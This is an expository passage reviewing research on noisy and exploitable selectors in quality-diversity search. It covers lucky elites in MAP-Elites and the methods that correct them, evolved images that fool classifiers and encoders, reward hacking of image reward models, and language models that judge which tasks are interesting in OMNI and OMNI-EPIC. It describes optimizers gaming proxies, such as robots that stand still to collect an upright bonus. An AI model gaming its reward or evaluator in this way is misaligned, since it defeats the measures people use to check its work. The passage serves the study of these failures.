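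To find out how much of an archive is due to luck, researchers run every elite many more times, average its scores and descriptors, and place it in an empty grid according to those averages. If several elites fall into the same cell, only the one with the best average score stays. The result is called the *corrected archive*. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) calls the original an *illusory archive*. The *QD-score loss* is the drop from the recorded QD-score to the corrected one, divided by the recorded one. An archive with a recorded QD-score of 1,000 and a corrected one of 400 has a loss of 60 per cent.

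The search has no access to these extra trials, so they are an independent check on random error. The number needed depends on the precision wanted. Fifty trials for each of 1,024 elites come to 51,200, a small addition to a search of a million trials. Flageat and Cully used 512 trials per elite, or about 524,000 in all. They had compared different numbers of trials with a reference of 16,384 and found that the error stopped shrinking noticeably beyond 512. They took medians instead of averages, which made little difference. Either summary can mislead when a candidate behaves in two distinct ways. For example, a robot that scores 2,000 in half its trials and 0 in the rest has an average of 1,000, a score it never gets.

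An elite can have a high recorded score and still behave badly. In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) ran MAP-Elites on four simulated walking robots, with a million single trials per run. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, the benchmark counts a score of 2,500 as having learned to move properly. The best hopper in the archive had a recorded score of 2,648.31, but when the researchers watched it, it hopped forward a few steps and fell over.

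They then ran each elite ten more times and compared its average score with its recorded score. The average recorded scores below are calculated from their published QD-scores and the share of cells filled.

| Robot | Average recorded score of an elite | Average change in new trials | Share of recorded score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | about 740 | −109 | 15 per cent |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | about 1,280 | −339 | 26 per cent |
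| Hopper (one leg) | about 1,470 | −509 | 35 per cent |
| Walker (two legs) | about 370 | −186 | 50 per cent |

These figures understate the problem because they leave every elite in its original cell. Grillotti and colleagues measured how noise affects the descriptors, which determine each elite's cell, on three tasks with 1,024 cells each: a robot arm, a walker, and an ant that should reach many different positions. They estimated each elite's probability of landing in its own cell in a new trial, then added up these probabilities to get the number of elites expected to do so if each were tried once more. For plain MAP-Elites, this number was 319 on the arm task, 20 on the walker task and 13 on the ant task, even though the researchers had already moved each elite to the cell that matched its average descriptor.

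Flageat and Cully tested MAP-Elites on an arm, a six-legged robot, a walker and an ant, and compared it with several methods designed for noise. MAP-Elites had the largest QD-score loss of all the methods. Even a crude control that generated random candidates, without trying to improve on any of them, had a significantly smaller loss on every task but the ant. On the walker, the control also had a higher corrected QD-score, so random generation produced a better archive than building on earlier winners. Flageat and Cully suggest that MAP-Elites keeps testing variants of the same solutions until one of them gets a lucky trial, as the argument about optimization pressure would predict.

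### Running each candidate more than once

The obvious fix is to run each new candidate N times and use its average fitness and descriptor. If the errors are independent, averaging divides their standard deviation by the square root of N, so 16 trials reduce it to a quarter. However, the search can then test only one-sixteenth as many candidates with the same total number of trials.

Repeated sampling has had mixed results. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, found that ten trials per candidate significantly reduced the QD-score loss on all four of their walking tasks. A small loss means that the recorded scores are accurate, but the archive can still be poor. In Flageat and Cully's comparison, repeated sampling reached about the same corrected QD-score as plain MAP-Elites on the six-legged robot and the ant,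 and it did worse when the budget per generation was smallest. They suspect that it rejects early, unsteady walkers that would have been useful stepping stones.

Grillotti and colleagues, by contrast, report a large gain on their ant task. With 32 trials per candidate, the corrected QD-score was 307, against 118 for plain MAP-Elites. They gave each method 430 million trials on this task, while Flageat and Cully's longest ant runs had about 49 million. The bigger budget may have made up for the slower search.

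*Adaptive sampling*, which Niels Justesen, Sebastian Risi and Mouret proposed in 2019, concentrates the extra trials on close contests. A newcomer can take a cell only after it has had as many trials as the current elite, and the program discards it earlier if it looks unpromising. Each challenge also gives the elite one more trial. If the new average places the elite in another cell, the program moves it there, and if too many of its trials land outside its cell, the program removes it. Each cell keeps a few reserves to replace an elite that is moved or removed. The method uses trials sparingly, but it has to run them one after another because each result determines the next trial. It is therefore very slow on modern hardware that can run thousands of simulations at once.

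Flageat and Cully designed two versions for such hardware. *Archive-sampling* empties the grid in every generation, runs all stored candidates once more, updates their averages and puts them back, so a lucky elite soon loses its place. But a newcomer with one lucky trial can still displace an elite that has been tested many times. *Parallel-adaptive-sampling* corrects this by giving each newcomer as many trials as the median elite has had. Neither method can be used without enough trials per generation to re-test the whole archive. On the ant, the hardest of the four tasks, both achieved higher corrected QD-scores than every other method. Parallel-adaptive-sampling did slightly better than archive-sampling but took longer.

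Comparing these results with those of fixed sampling suggests that it matters when a method tests its candidates. Fixed sampling tests each candidate strictly before admitting it to the archive and never retests it. The two newer methods admit a promising candidate early and keep testing it, so an unsteady walker can have offspring before the program removes it.

### Keeping many candidates in each cell

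*Deep-Grid* uses no extra trials. Each cell holds many candidates, 50 in the original version, instead of one elite. Every new candidate enters the cell that matches its descriptor. If the cell is full, it replaces a randomly chosen candidate, even one with higher fitness. To choose a parent, the program picks a cell at random and then a candidate within it, with fitter candidates more likely to be picked.

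Any record can be replaced under this rule, so a lucky trial has only a temporary effect. If a candidate's offspring reliably land in the same cell and do well there, its relatives gradually fill the cell, and their scores together serve as repeated measurements of one design. However, the program also discards good candidates and has trouble settling on the best ones.

Deep-Grid was the best method in Flageat and Cully's comparison on three of the four tasks, at almost every budget, but it did badly on the ant. In the 2022 experiments by Flageat and colleagues, where neural networks with about 20,000 parameters controlled the robots, Deep-Grid's QD-score loss was close to that of plain MAP-Elites. They think its basic assumption fails there. With so many parameters and only one to four descriptor values, two networks in the same cell may have little in common, and the score of one is then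 poor evidence about the other.

The same study found that the way a search generates candidates also affects how many lucky scores its archive keeps. *PGA-MAP-Elites* fills its archive by the same rules as MAP-Elites and runs each candidate once, but it makes half of its candidates by adjusting existing controllers in the direction that a second neural network predicts will earn more reward. That network learns from many earlier trials, so one lucky trial has little influence on it. When the researchers re-tested its archives, the best score fell by less than 5 per cent on the half-cheetah and the ant, and by less than 20 per cent on all four tasks. With plain MAP-Elites, the best score fell significantly more on every task.

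### Repairing a finished archive

The *Archive Reproducibility Improvement Algorithm* (ARIA) by Grillotti and colleagues starts after the search has ended. For each elite, it finds the cell that matches the average descriptor. It then makes thousands of slightly altered versions of the elite, runs them, ranks the results and moves the elite's parameters towards the versions that did best. The ranking uses the score

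o = f, if the trial lands in the target cell,
o = f_min − (distance from the centre of the cell), if it doesn't,

where f is the fitness and f_min the lowest possible fitness. Any trial inside the cell therefore ranks above any trial outside it, and fitness counts only among those inside. After up to 100 such steps per elite, ARIA turns to the cells that are still empty. It takes the candidate from a neighbouring cell and adjusts it in the same way until it fits the empty one.

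Grillotti and colleagues gave the other methods the same total number of trials. They rescaled fitness to between 0 and 1, so no method could exceed a corrected QD-score of 1,024.

| Task | MAP-Elites, one trial per candidate | MAP-Elites, 32 trials per candidate | Best version of ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 506 | 534 | 722 |
| Ant | 118 | 307 | 766 |
| Walker | 67 | 169 | 248 |

On the ant task, ARIA filled more cells with reproducible behaviour than the illusory archive had appeared to fill. Re-running every elite once would now confirm about 454 cells, up from 13 before ARIA.

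ARIA needs about 420 million trials on each of the arm and ant tasks, since it runs 4,096 trials per step and takes 100 steps for each of 1,024 cells. The search that produced the starting archive used two million. A simulator can run 420 million trials, in 10 hours for the ant, but a physical robot can't. ARIA also depends on its starting point. On the walker task, the version that started from an ordinary MAP-Elites archive reached only 81, less than half the result of running each candidate 32 times. The version that reached 248 started from a single controller already optimized for fitness.

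The Extract-QD framework (2025) treats methods of this kind as sets of interchangeable modules that an experimenter can combine for a new task. This is useful because no method compared here was best on every task and budget.

### When the score is wrong every time

All these repairs work only on errors that change from one trial to the next, so they can't correct a score that is wrong in the same way every time.

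Tjanaka and colleagues describe an example from the same family of simulated walkers. The reward included a bonus for staying upright, meant to help robots early in training, and one training method produced robots that stood still and collected the bonus. Such a robot would average about the same score over a thousand trials as it got in one, so it would keep its place in a corrected archive. Methods that favour reproducible behaviour could even rank it above a robot that is just learning to walk and sometimes falls.

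Descriptors can also be reliably misleading. In the walking tasks, a robot can produce many different ground-contact values by lifting its feet up and down in place. MAP-Elites filled at least 98 per cent of the cells for each of the four robots, but much of that variety may be of little use for walking.

Removing the randomness from a task doesn't help either, and may hide the problem. Flageat and colleagues also built versions of their four tasks in which every joint starts at exactly zero. The simulator then produces the same result each time, so the corrected archive would be identical to the recorded one and the measured loss would be zero. Yet a controller that happens to stay upright only from that posture would keep its full score. This is a systematic error, like the blind spots of a neural network that scores images, and detecting it takes a different test, such as other starting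 postures, a second simulator or a real robot.

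## Images evolved to satisfy a neural network classifier

A neural network that scores images makes the same mistakes every time, so a search can build on them for as long as it runs.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures with MAP-Elites. Their selector was a network built to recognize objects in photographs, and they kept the pictures it scored highest. They had hoped that people would recognize the pictures too, but many were static or abstract patterns that the network classified as lions, starfish or motorcycles with near certainty.

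### One archive cell for each class

The main selector was AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. For each picture, AlexNet computes one number per class, then rescales the numbers to be positive and add up to 1. Each rescaled number is its *confidence* in that class. If all classes received equal confidence, each would get 0.1 per cent.

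The archive had one cell for each class, and the classifier's confidence in that class was the fitness score. Ordinary MAP-Elites uses a descriptor to assign each candidate to a single cell. In this version, each new picture competed for all 1,000 cells and replaced the elite in every cell where it scored higher, so a mutated copy of the best lizard picture could become the new elite for spaniels.

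Nguyen and colleagues represented the pictures in two ways. The *direct* encoding stores the colour of every pixel, and these values start as random noise and mutate independently. The *indirect* encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Since one formula colours the whole picture, patterns tend to repeat. For example, passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve centred on the middle makes the left and right halves match, and passing it through a sine wave produces stripes.

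The second encoding could produce recognizable pictures. Users of the Picbreeder website had already evolved some with CPPNs, and the top label AlexNet gave these pictures was often related to the name the users had given them.

The researchers ran the same experiment on LeNet, a smaller network trained on 60,000 examples to classify handwritten digits. LeNet misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of real digits.

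### High scores for unrecognizable pictures

| Selector | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (10 digits) | Raw pixels | 200 | 99.99 per cent |
| LeNet (10 digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99 per cent |
| AlexNet (1,000 classes) | Raw pixels | 20,000 | 21.59 per cent |
| AlexNet (1,000 classes) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11 per cent |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3 per cent on 50,000 real photographs, and 86.7 per cent on those it classified correctly. Its confidence score therefore couldn't distinguish a typical CPPN pattern from a photograph it had classified correctly. Evolving raw pixels directly was much less effective against AlexNet, but images that looked like static still scored at least 99 per cent in 45 classes.

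The CPPN pictures often had recognizable features of the class they were assigned. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. People who were told the label could often see where it came from, but would not have guessed it from the picture alone. A picture could score well without showing the whole object, as long as it had the features that set its class apart from the other 999 classes.

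Many of the pictures repeated such a feature many times. When the researchers deleted some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often dropped a little. They infer that such networks learn parts and textures more than an object's overall structure, since a network that had learned the structure should be less confident that a picture with many pairs of ears shows a fox.

Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fake. ImageNet contains many breeds, so AlexNet had seen more pictures of these animals, which may have made it more reliable at classifying them. Another possible reason is that AlexNet's confidences across all classes must add up to 1. A picture that looks like a Japanese spaniel also looks like a Blenheim spaniel, so neither class gets a high score. The experiment didn't separate the two explanations.

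Nguyen and colleagues got the same result without evolution. They adjusted pixels directly in the direction that raised AlexNet's confidence, and again reached 99.99 per cent with mostly unrecognizable pictures. When they added a penalty on extreme pixel values, the pictures became more recognizable and the average confidence fell to 98.6 per cent. With a stronger penalty and some blurring, many classes never reached 99 per cent. A selector that ranked by confidence alone would therefore have discarded the more recognizable pictures.

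### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues favour an explanation based on the difference between discriminative and generative models. A *discriminative* model learns p(y | X), the probability of a label y given a picture X. Its training rewards it for placing the boundaries between classes correctly, but hardly constrains what it does in regions with no training pictures.

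A simplified case shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a classifier separates starfish from other pictures by a single measurement x, the amount of orange. Among starfish, x is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Among the other pictures the mean is −1, with the same spread, and the two groups are equally common. The correct probability is then

p(starfish | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

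An average starfish, with x = 1, gets 88 per cent. A picture with x = 5 gets 99.995 per cent, although only about one starfish in 32,000 is that orange. The formula is exactly right for pictures from the two groups, but a plain orange rectangle comes from neither, and the classifier has no output for "neither". This is an example of the extremal kind of Goodhart's law.

A *generative* model learns the joint probability p(y, X), which also yields p(X), the probability of encountering such a picture. In the example, pictures with x = 5 are about 3,400 times rarer than pictures with x = 1, so a selector could discount their scores. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this remedy because the generative models of 2014 couldn't model a collection as large and detailed as ImageNet. They called their account a leading hypothesis. Clune later told the science magazine Nautilus that he didn't know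 of anyone who had "a very good handle on why this is happening".

### Retraining the selector on its own mistakes

An obvious repair is to show the network its errors. Nguyen and colleagues did this in a cycle:

1. They evolved pictures that got high confidence from the current network.
2. They added these pictures to the training data under a new label for fooling images.
3. They trained a new network on the enlarged set.
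4. They evolved new pictures against the new network.

For digits, they continued until they had 15 networks, including the original. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell to 72.5 per cent for the fourth network and 76.1 per cent for the seventh, but it was above 97 per cent for every other retrained network, including 99.15 per cent for the last. Each round of retraining closed off some ways to fool the network, but the search found others.

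For ImageNet, a single round cut the median from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on photographs. This required 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and a smaller share gave no protection.

To find out what the new network had learned, the researchers showed it 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder. It classified 45 of them (64 per cent) as fooling images, although it had not been trained on pictures like them. It had partly learned to recognize the style of the image generator. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the repair worked better here than for digits because the style of CPPN pictures is easier to tell apart from photographs than from pen strokes.

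That outcome is reasonable when defending a photograph classifier, but poor for an open-ended search, because every candidate comes from the same generator. The retrained selector would give lower scores to most of the pictures that people had liked, as well as to the nonsense.

### Transfer between networks, and an ensemble of three

If different networks made unrelated mistakes, researchers could use a second network to detect the first one's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by evolving images to satisfy one network and then running them through another.

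| Networks compared | Pictures given the same label by both | Both at least 99 per cent confident |
|---|---|---|
| Two ImageNet networks, same design | 62.8 and 65.9 per cent | 5.0 and 7.2 per cent |
| Two digit networks, same design | 43.3 and 48.7 per cent | 27.3 per cent each way |
| AlexNet and GoogLeNet | 17.3 and 20.7 per cent | not reported |

Each cell gives one figure for each direction of the test. Networks of the same design, which differed only in their random starting values, shared many errors. GoogLeNet and AlexNet have different designs but still gave the same label to about a fifth of the pictures, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. All the ImageNet networks were trained on the same photographs, so each could learn the features that happened to separate the classes in them.

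A second design would therefore have caught about four in five fooling pictures, provided that it was used only after the search had ended. The researchers also tried a selector that averaged the confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2 per cent, and the search had found pictures that scored at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Three scores can't average 90 per cent if one is below 70, so each of those pictures had scored well with all three networks.

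The ensemble made the search harder, as the lower median suggests. But once a network's score counts towards selection, the search can optimize against it, so the score is no longer an independent check. The same applies to a smaller precaution in the original experiment, which averaged AlexNet's score over ten crops and mirror images of each picture. The search found patterns that scored well on all of them.

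### The same pictures in an art exhibition

On Picbreeder, people were the selector. According to the engineering magazine JPT, a user saw 15 variations on one picture, typically clicked on the most interesting one, and then saw 15 variations on that. By repeating this, users arrived at butterflies, faces, and the skull that automated search later failed to reproduce when the skull was its target.

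Clicking takes time, so Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed an automated version, the *Innovation Engine*. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, describes it as an evolutionary algorithm that collects varied outputs, combined with a neural network that recognizes what is new and judges its quality. Novelty formulas count every screen of static as different. The hope was that a network able to recognize churches and butterflies could reward new kinds of things instead.

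In practice, the first Innovation Engine was the fooling experiment with its results interpreted differently. It evolved CPPN-encoded pictures to maximize a pretrained image classifier's confidence, with one cell per ImageNet class. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) notes that this approach had produced images resembling strawberries, televisions and doughnuts, and that the same team had pointed out how easily such images fool a network. The classifier alone can't have kept static out, because AlexNet assigned static images to 45 classes with near certainty. The absence of static is probably due largely to the CPPN encoding, which rarely produces it.

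Nguyen and colleagues entered some of the CPPN pictures in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The jury accepted 35.5 per cent of submissions and gave awards to 21.3 per cent. The evolved pictures won an award and were then shown in the university's art museum.

Whether the selector failed thus depends on the ideal objective. If the aim was pictures that people would recognize without a label, it failed for most classes, even though its scores indicated success. It did rather well if the aim was a varied collection of striking images, and the 1,000 different classes helped by directing the search toward many kinds of image. But the award is weak evidence about the collection as a whole, because the jury saw only the images the researchers chose to submit.

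Lehman, Risi and Clune extended the method to solid objects and included a test with people. A CPPN determined the material and colour at each point in space. The program rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the classifier's six confidences for a class to get the object's fitness for that class. One bad view could therefore lower the score sharply, as five views at 90 per cent and one at 10 per cent give a product of 6 per cent. After 2.5 million evaluations, the better of two long runs had an average confidence above 85 per cent in 18.2 per cent of the classes.

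Twenty-three volunteers then answered 20 questions. Each question named a class and showed three evolved objects to rank by how closely they resembled it: one that the classifier gave over 95 per cent confidence for that class, one that it gave about 20 per cent, and one that it had confidently assigned to a different class. The volunteers ranked the first two significantly above the third, and the third was not the overall favourite in any question. Their rankings generally agreed with the classifier's.

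This is better evidence than the art prize, but the test was easy to pass. The questions came only from classes where the search had succeeded, and the volunteers knew what each object was meant to be. Many of the 2014 fooling images also made sense to people who knew the label. The reported significance test doesn't show that raising the classifier's confidence from 20 to 95 per cent made an object look more like its class.

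The classifier recognised the objects less well once they were printed. Lehman and colleagues had five of them made in coloured sandstone and showed the classifier photographs of the prints. It ranked the correct label first only for the starfish. Its first choice for the hammerhead shark was a hammer, and the correct label came eighth. Its first choice for the mushroom was a bolete, a type of wild mushroom, and its fifth choice for the goldfinch was a lorikeet, another colourful bird. Some of the wrong labels were related to the right ones, so the printed objects had kept some of the features the search had found.

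### Newer vision models as scorers

AlexNet is long obsolete. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later designs, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also gave the search much larger budgets and added a simpler method, SPOOF, which starts from a black picture, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time and keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises.

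The table gives the median confidence in per cent, with the number of scored pictures per class in brackets.

| Network | CPPN (2,000) | CPPN (50,000) | Raw pixels (8,000) | Raw pixels (50,000) | SPOOF (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8 | 99.2 | 25.9 | 99.9 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 81.8 | 28.7 | 79.5 | 98.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 99.5 | 99.6 |

AlexNet's apparent resistance to raw pixels disappeared when the search grew about sixfold. The median in 2014 was low because the search budget was limited, and the 11.7 per cent after retraining might also have risen with a longer search. The newest of the three designs was the easiest to fool with noise. SPOOF changed less than 4 per cent of the picture on average, so most of its successful images were almost entirely black.

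Retraining helped little this time. After Gupta and colleagues added a class for fooling images, SPOOF needed a larger budget but still reached at least 97 per cent on all three networks. Retraining clearly worked only for ResNet-50 against raw pixels, where the median fell from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent. These results don't contradict the 2014 study, because it retrained the whole of AlexNet, while Gupta and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of each network.

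Many current systems score images with *encoders* rather than classifiers like these. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between that list and a target list. CLIP-style encoders do the same for text, so they can measure how well a picture matches a caption. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the one-value-at-a-time method to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and to DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone. They started from a white picture and counted an attempt as successful if the result matched its target better than any of 999 alternatives.

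With OpenCLIP and captions of the form "a photo of a" followed by a class name, 94.1 per cent of attempts succeeded. The average similarity was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. With DINOv3, 85.8 per cent succeeded, and the median similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for real photographs. The OpenCLIP pictures differed from plain white in about 440 of 150,528 colour values, which a person sees as a few coloured dots. The same number of randomly placed dots had almost no effect. Larger versions of DINOv3 were harder to fool with the same budget, but 72.5 per cent of attempts still succeeded on the largest one tested.

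These dots rarely fool a second model, unlike many of the CPPN patterns. Only 0.6 per cent of the pictures made for OpenCLIP also fooled DINOv3, and 1.1 per cent fooled an OpenCLIP model that divides pictures into larger patches. Mild compression or a small crop also sharply reduced the success rate. CPPN patterns may transfer better because they contain colours and textures that occur in photographs of the class.

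A designer could therefore catch most of these pictures with little computation by cropping the winners and scoring them again with a different encoder. This check is much less reassuring if the search can use the new scores, as with AlexNet's ten crops and the ensemble of three.

The same difficulty now affects the training of image generators. Developers often tune a generator to raise its score from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which pictures people will prefer. This process trains one generator and keeps no archive, but it still optimizes a learned proxy. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse. Stopping the training early limits this decline but does not remove its cause.

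Reward models also share errors. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined widely used models of aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt. Each had its own biases, but all failed to penalize structural artifacts, which are visible defects in how a picture is put together. Averaging such models would not correct this shared error. To address it, the paper adds a reward model specifically for detecting artifacts.

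*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further in the same direction. One of its reward models learned from about 5 million votes between pairs of pictures from more than 100 generators. It gives each picture a score s, and the predicted probability that a voter prefers picture A to picture B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

This has the same form as the starfish formula, and the votes constrain it only for pictures like those people compared. Training therefore combines it with a second preference model, a score for including what the prompt asked for, a score for leaving out unwanted additions, and a penalty for reward hacking. That penalty targets behaviours the developers have already observed, much as the retrained AlexNet learned from fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had already collected.

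## OMNI: a language model decides which tasks are interesting

OMNI, a 2023 method by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, trains an agent by reinforcement learning on many tasks and uses a language model to decide which of them are worth practicing. An image classifier can indicate what a picture resembles, but it can't make this kind of judgment about whether the picture was worth making.

Zhang and colleagues rejected hand-written novelty formulas because of Goodhart's law, but they still needed a way to rule out trivial task variations that learning progress would keep rewarding, such as arranging silverware in slightly new ways. People recognize such tasks as pointless even when they can't say why. They also often write about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on that writing should recognize pointless tasks too. The paper calls a foundation model used this way a *model of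 interestingness*.

Zhang and colleagues accept that Goodhart's law applies to this measure too, and they expect any such model to show pathologies once something optimizes against it. How much we can learn about that danger from their results depends on whether anything in their experiments optimized against the model.

### From learning progress to task weights

OMNI repeats four steps during training:

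1. The program tests the agent on every task and corrects each success rate for luck. If the agent succeeds at rate t and random actions succeed at rate r, the corrected rate is (t − r) / (1 − r).
2. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of this rate. The gap between them is the task's learning progress, which sets the task's weight.
3. The language model labels each task as interesting or boring.
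4. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then draws the next training tasks at random in proportion to the weights.

Before taking the gap in step 2, the program transforms both averages with

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).

This enlarges differences between low success rates. The gap between 10 and 20 per cent becomes 0.19, while the gap between 80 and 90 per cent becomes 0.015. A task the agent has only begun to learn therefore gets about 13 times as much credit for the same change as one it has nearly mastered. Falling success rates also count, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.

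Step 3 labels the tasks in rounds. The program takes the task the agent does best, say collecting wood, and marks it as interesting. It then prompts the language model to pick out the remaining tasks that would be boring for someone who can already do that one. Collecting two to ten pieces of wood would be labelled boring in this round. The program repeats this with the unlabelled task the agent does best, perhaps placing a table, until every task has a label.

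Weighting a task by 0.001 nearly removes it from practice. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all have the same learning progress, correct labels cut the boring tasks' share of practice from 86 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It had 15 interesting tasks that build on one another, such as making a stone pickaxe, and 90 boring tasks that are numerical repeats of them. GPT-3 supplied the labels "interesting" and "boring". Zhang and colleagues also added 1,023 extremely hard tasks, which the program always counted as failed.

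The second experiment used BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". It had 1,364 tasks of up to five instructions each, and GPT-4 did the labelling. In both worlds, a task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time. The figures are medians over ten runs of 100 million steps.

| Measure | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
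|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | 10 per cent | 52 per cent | 78 per cent |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| BabyAI: average success on all tasks | 0.47 per cent | 0.59 per cent | 0.75 per cent |

OMNI did significantly better than learning progress alone on every measure, although in BabyAI none of the agents learned much. In Crafter, the OMNI agent even learned more of the boring tasks, which it hardly practised. Presumably an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect five pieces of it.

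### How good the labels were

Zhang and colleagues checked the labels against an *oracle*, a hand-written rule for which tasks are interesting. Agents trained with the oracle did about as well as agents trained with the language model. Across all measures in both worlds, only one comparison showed a significant difference.

This was an easy test, at least in Crafter. The prompt contained three worked examples, and each marked variants of a mastered task as uninteresting. In one, the player can already collect wood, so collecting two or three pieces is labeled "False". The distractors in the experiment were variants of the same kind, so GPT-3 could do well by continuing the pattern, regardless of what it had learned about human taste.

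A variation with compound tasks is better evidence, since the published Crafter examples don't include any. Zhang and colleagues added every pair of interesting tasks, such as collecting wood and then making a stone pickaxe, to the set of boring tasks. In these shorter runs, OMNI and the oracle each learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks, while learning progress alone learned 9.

OMNI also tested a control based on the idea of novelty search. The control converted each task description into a list of numbers, grouped similar descriptions, and treated a task as boring if its group already contained one marked interesting. When the distractors were numerical repeats, this formula did as well as GPT-3. It did significantly worse once compound tasks were added, perhaps because the wording of "collect wood and stone" differs more from "collect wood" than "collect coal" does, even though the compound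 task teaches less. This supports using a language model, but the formula was already inaccurate before anything had optimized against it.

GPT-3 made a mistake when the distractors included synonyms. It labelled "gather wood" as boring for an agent that could already "collect wood". That would be sensible for a person, but this agent received each task as a bare set of words and had to learn the two phrases separately. With these labels the agent learned 307 tasks, barely more than the 302 for learning progress alone, while the oracle's agent learned 389. Zhang and colleagues then told GPT-3 in the prompt that the agent didn't understand synonyms, and the number rose to 393. The fix only required a change to the prompt, but they needed an oracle to see the shortfall, and they acknowledge that people couldn't always write one for a more complex world.

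### Filtering a fixed list

This setup put no optimization pressure on the language model. Zhang and colleagues wrote the task lists before training began, and training could not add or reword tasks. The agent's reward came from completing tasks, so it gained nothing by influencing the labels. A selector like this *filters fixed options*. It can make mistakes, as it did with synonyms, but the fixed list limits how many tasks it can misjudge.

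A selector can make more mistakes when the candidates adapt to it. Suppose a language model rejects dull tasks unless their descriptions are dramatic, so that it rejects "collect wood" but accepts "rescue the last logs from the burning forest". If one in a hundred dull tasks on a fixed list has a dramatic description, the model wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the dull tasks. But if a generator writes new tasks in the style of those that passed, the next hundred dull tasks may all have dramatic descriptions. The error rate on dull tasks would then rise from 1 to 100 per cent, even though the model itself had not changed.

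Zhang and colleagues partly did this in their third experiment, which had no task list. The agent was a robot in a simulated kitchen. Given the tasks the robot did well and those it couldn't do yet, GPT-4 suggested three new ones that were learnable and interesting. It also wrote the conditions for checking whether the robot had completed them. After a million steps, the OMNI agent had learned 13 tasks, with success on at least 60 per cent of attempts. An agent trained using learning progress alone learned two, and one trained with uniform sampling learned none.

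These results mainly show that GPT-4 can suggest feasible tasks, and give little evidence about whether those tasks are interesting. The two baselines drew random tasks with up to ten goals in a row, such as picking up and breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. GPT-4 suggested tasks such as picking up a knife. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result of learning progress to tasks that were too difficult. They also tested each method only on tasks that had already come up in its training.

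The suggestions adapted to the robot's abilities, but no separate judge scored them for interest, and GPT-4 itself stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues describe a real test, which would fine-tune a task generator to produce whatever the model of interestingness labels as interesting. They expect that the labels might then stop being a good indicator of interestingness. They suggest retraining the model on fresh human ratings as often as necessary, but they tried neither the fine-tuning nor the retraining.

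### OMNI-EPIC: one model writes the tasks and another filters them

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) separates generating tasks from evaluating whether they are interesting. A language model receives a handful of similar tasks from an archive, including some a robot has learned and some it has failed, and proposes a new task in words. Given another prompt, a language model turns the proposal into a program that defines the simulated world, the reward and a test for success. A second model of interestingness then compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive. The system discards the task if this model rates it uninteresting. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on it, and the result goes into the archive.

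Here candidates can adapt to the selector, since tasks that pass the filter become examples for later proposals. A dull task that passes could therefore lead to more dull tasks. But the adaptation is weak, because the archive doesn't store rejected tasks and so gives the writer no direct information about what the filter rejects. The filter also rejects very little. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues present in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected 1. That is about 1.05 candidates for each one that passed the filter, while FunSearch needed about a million for one useful discovery.

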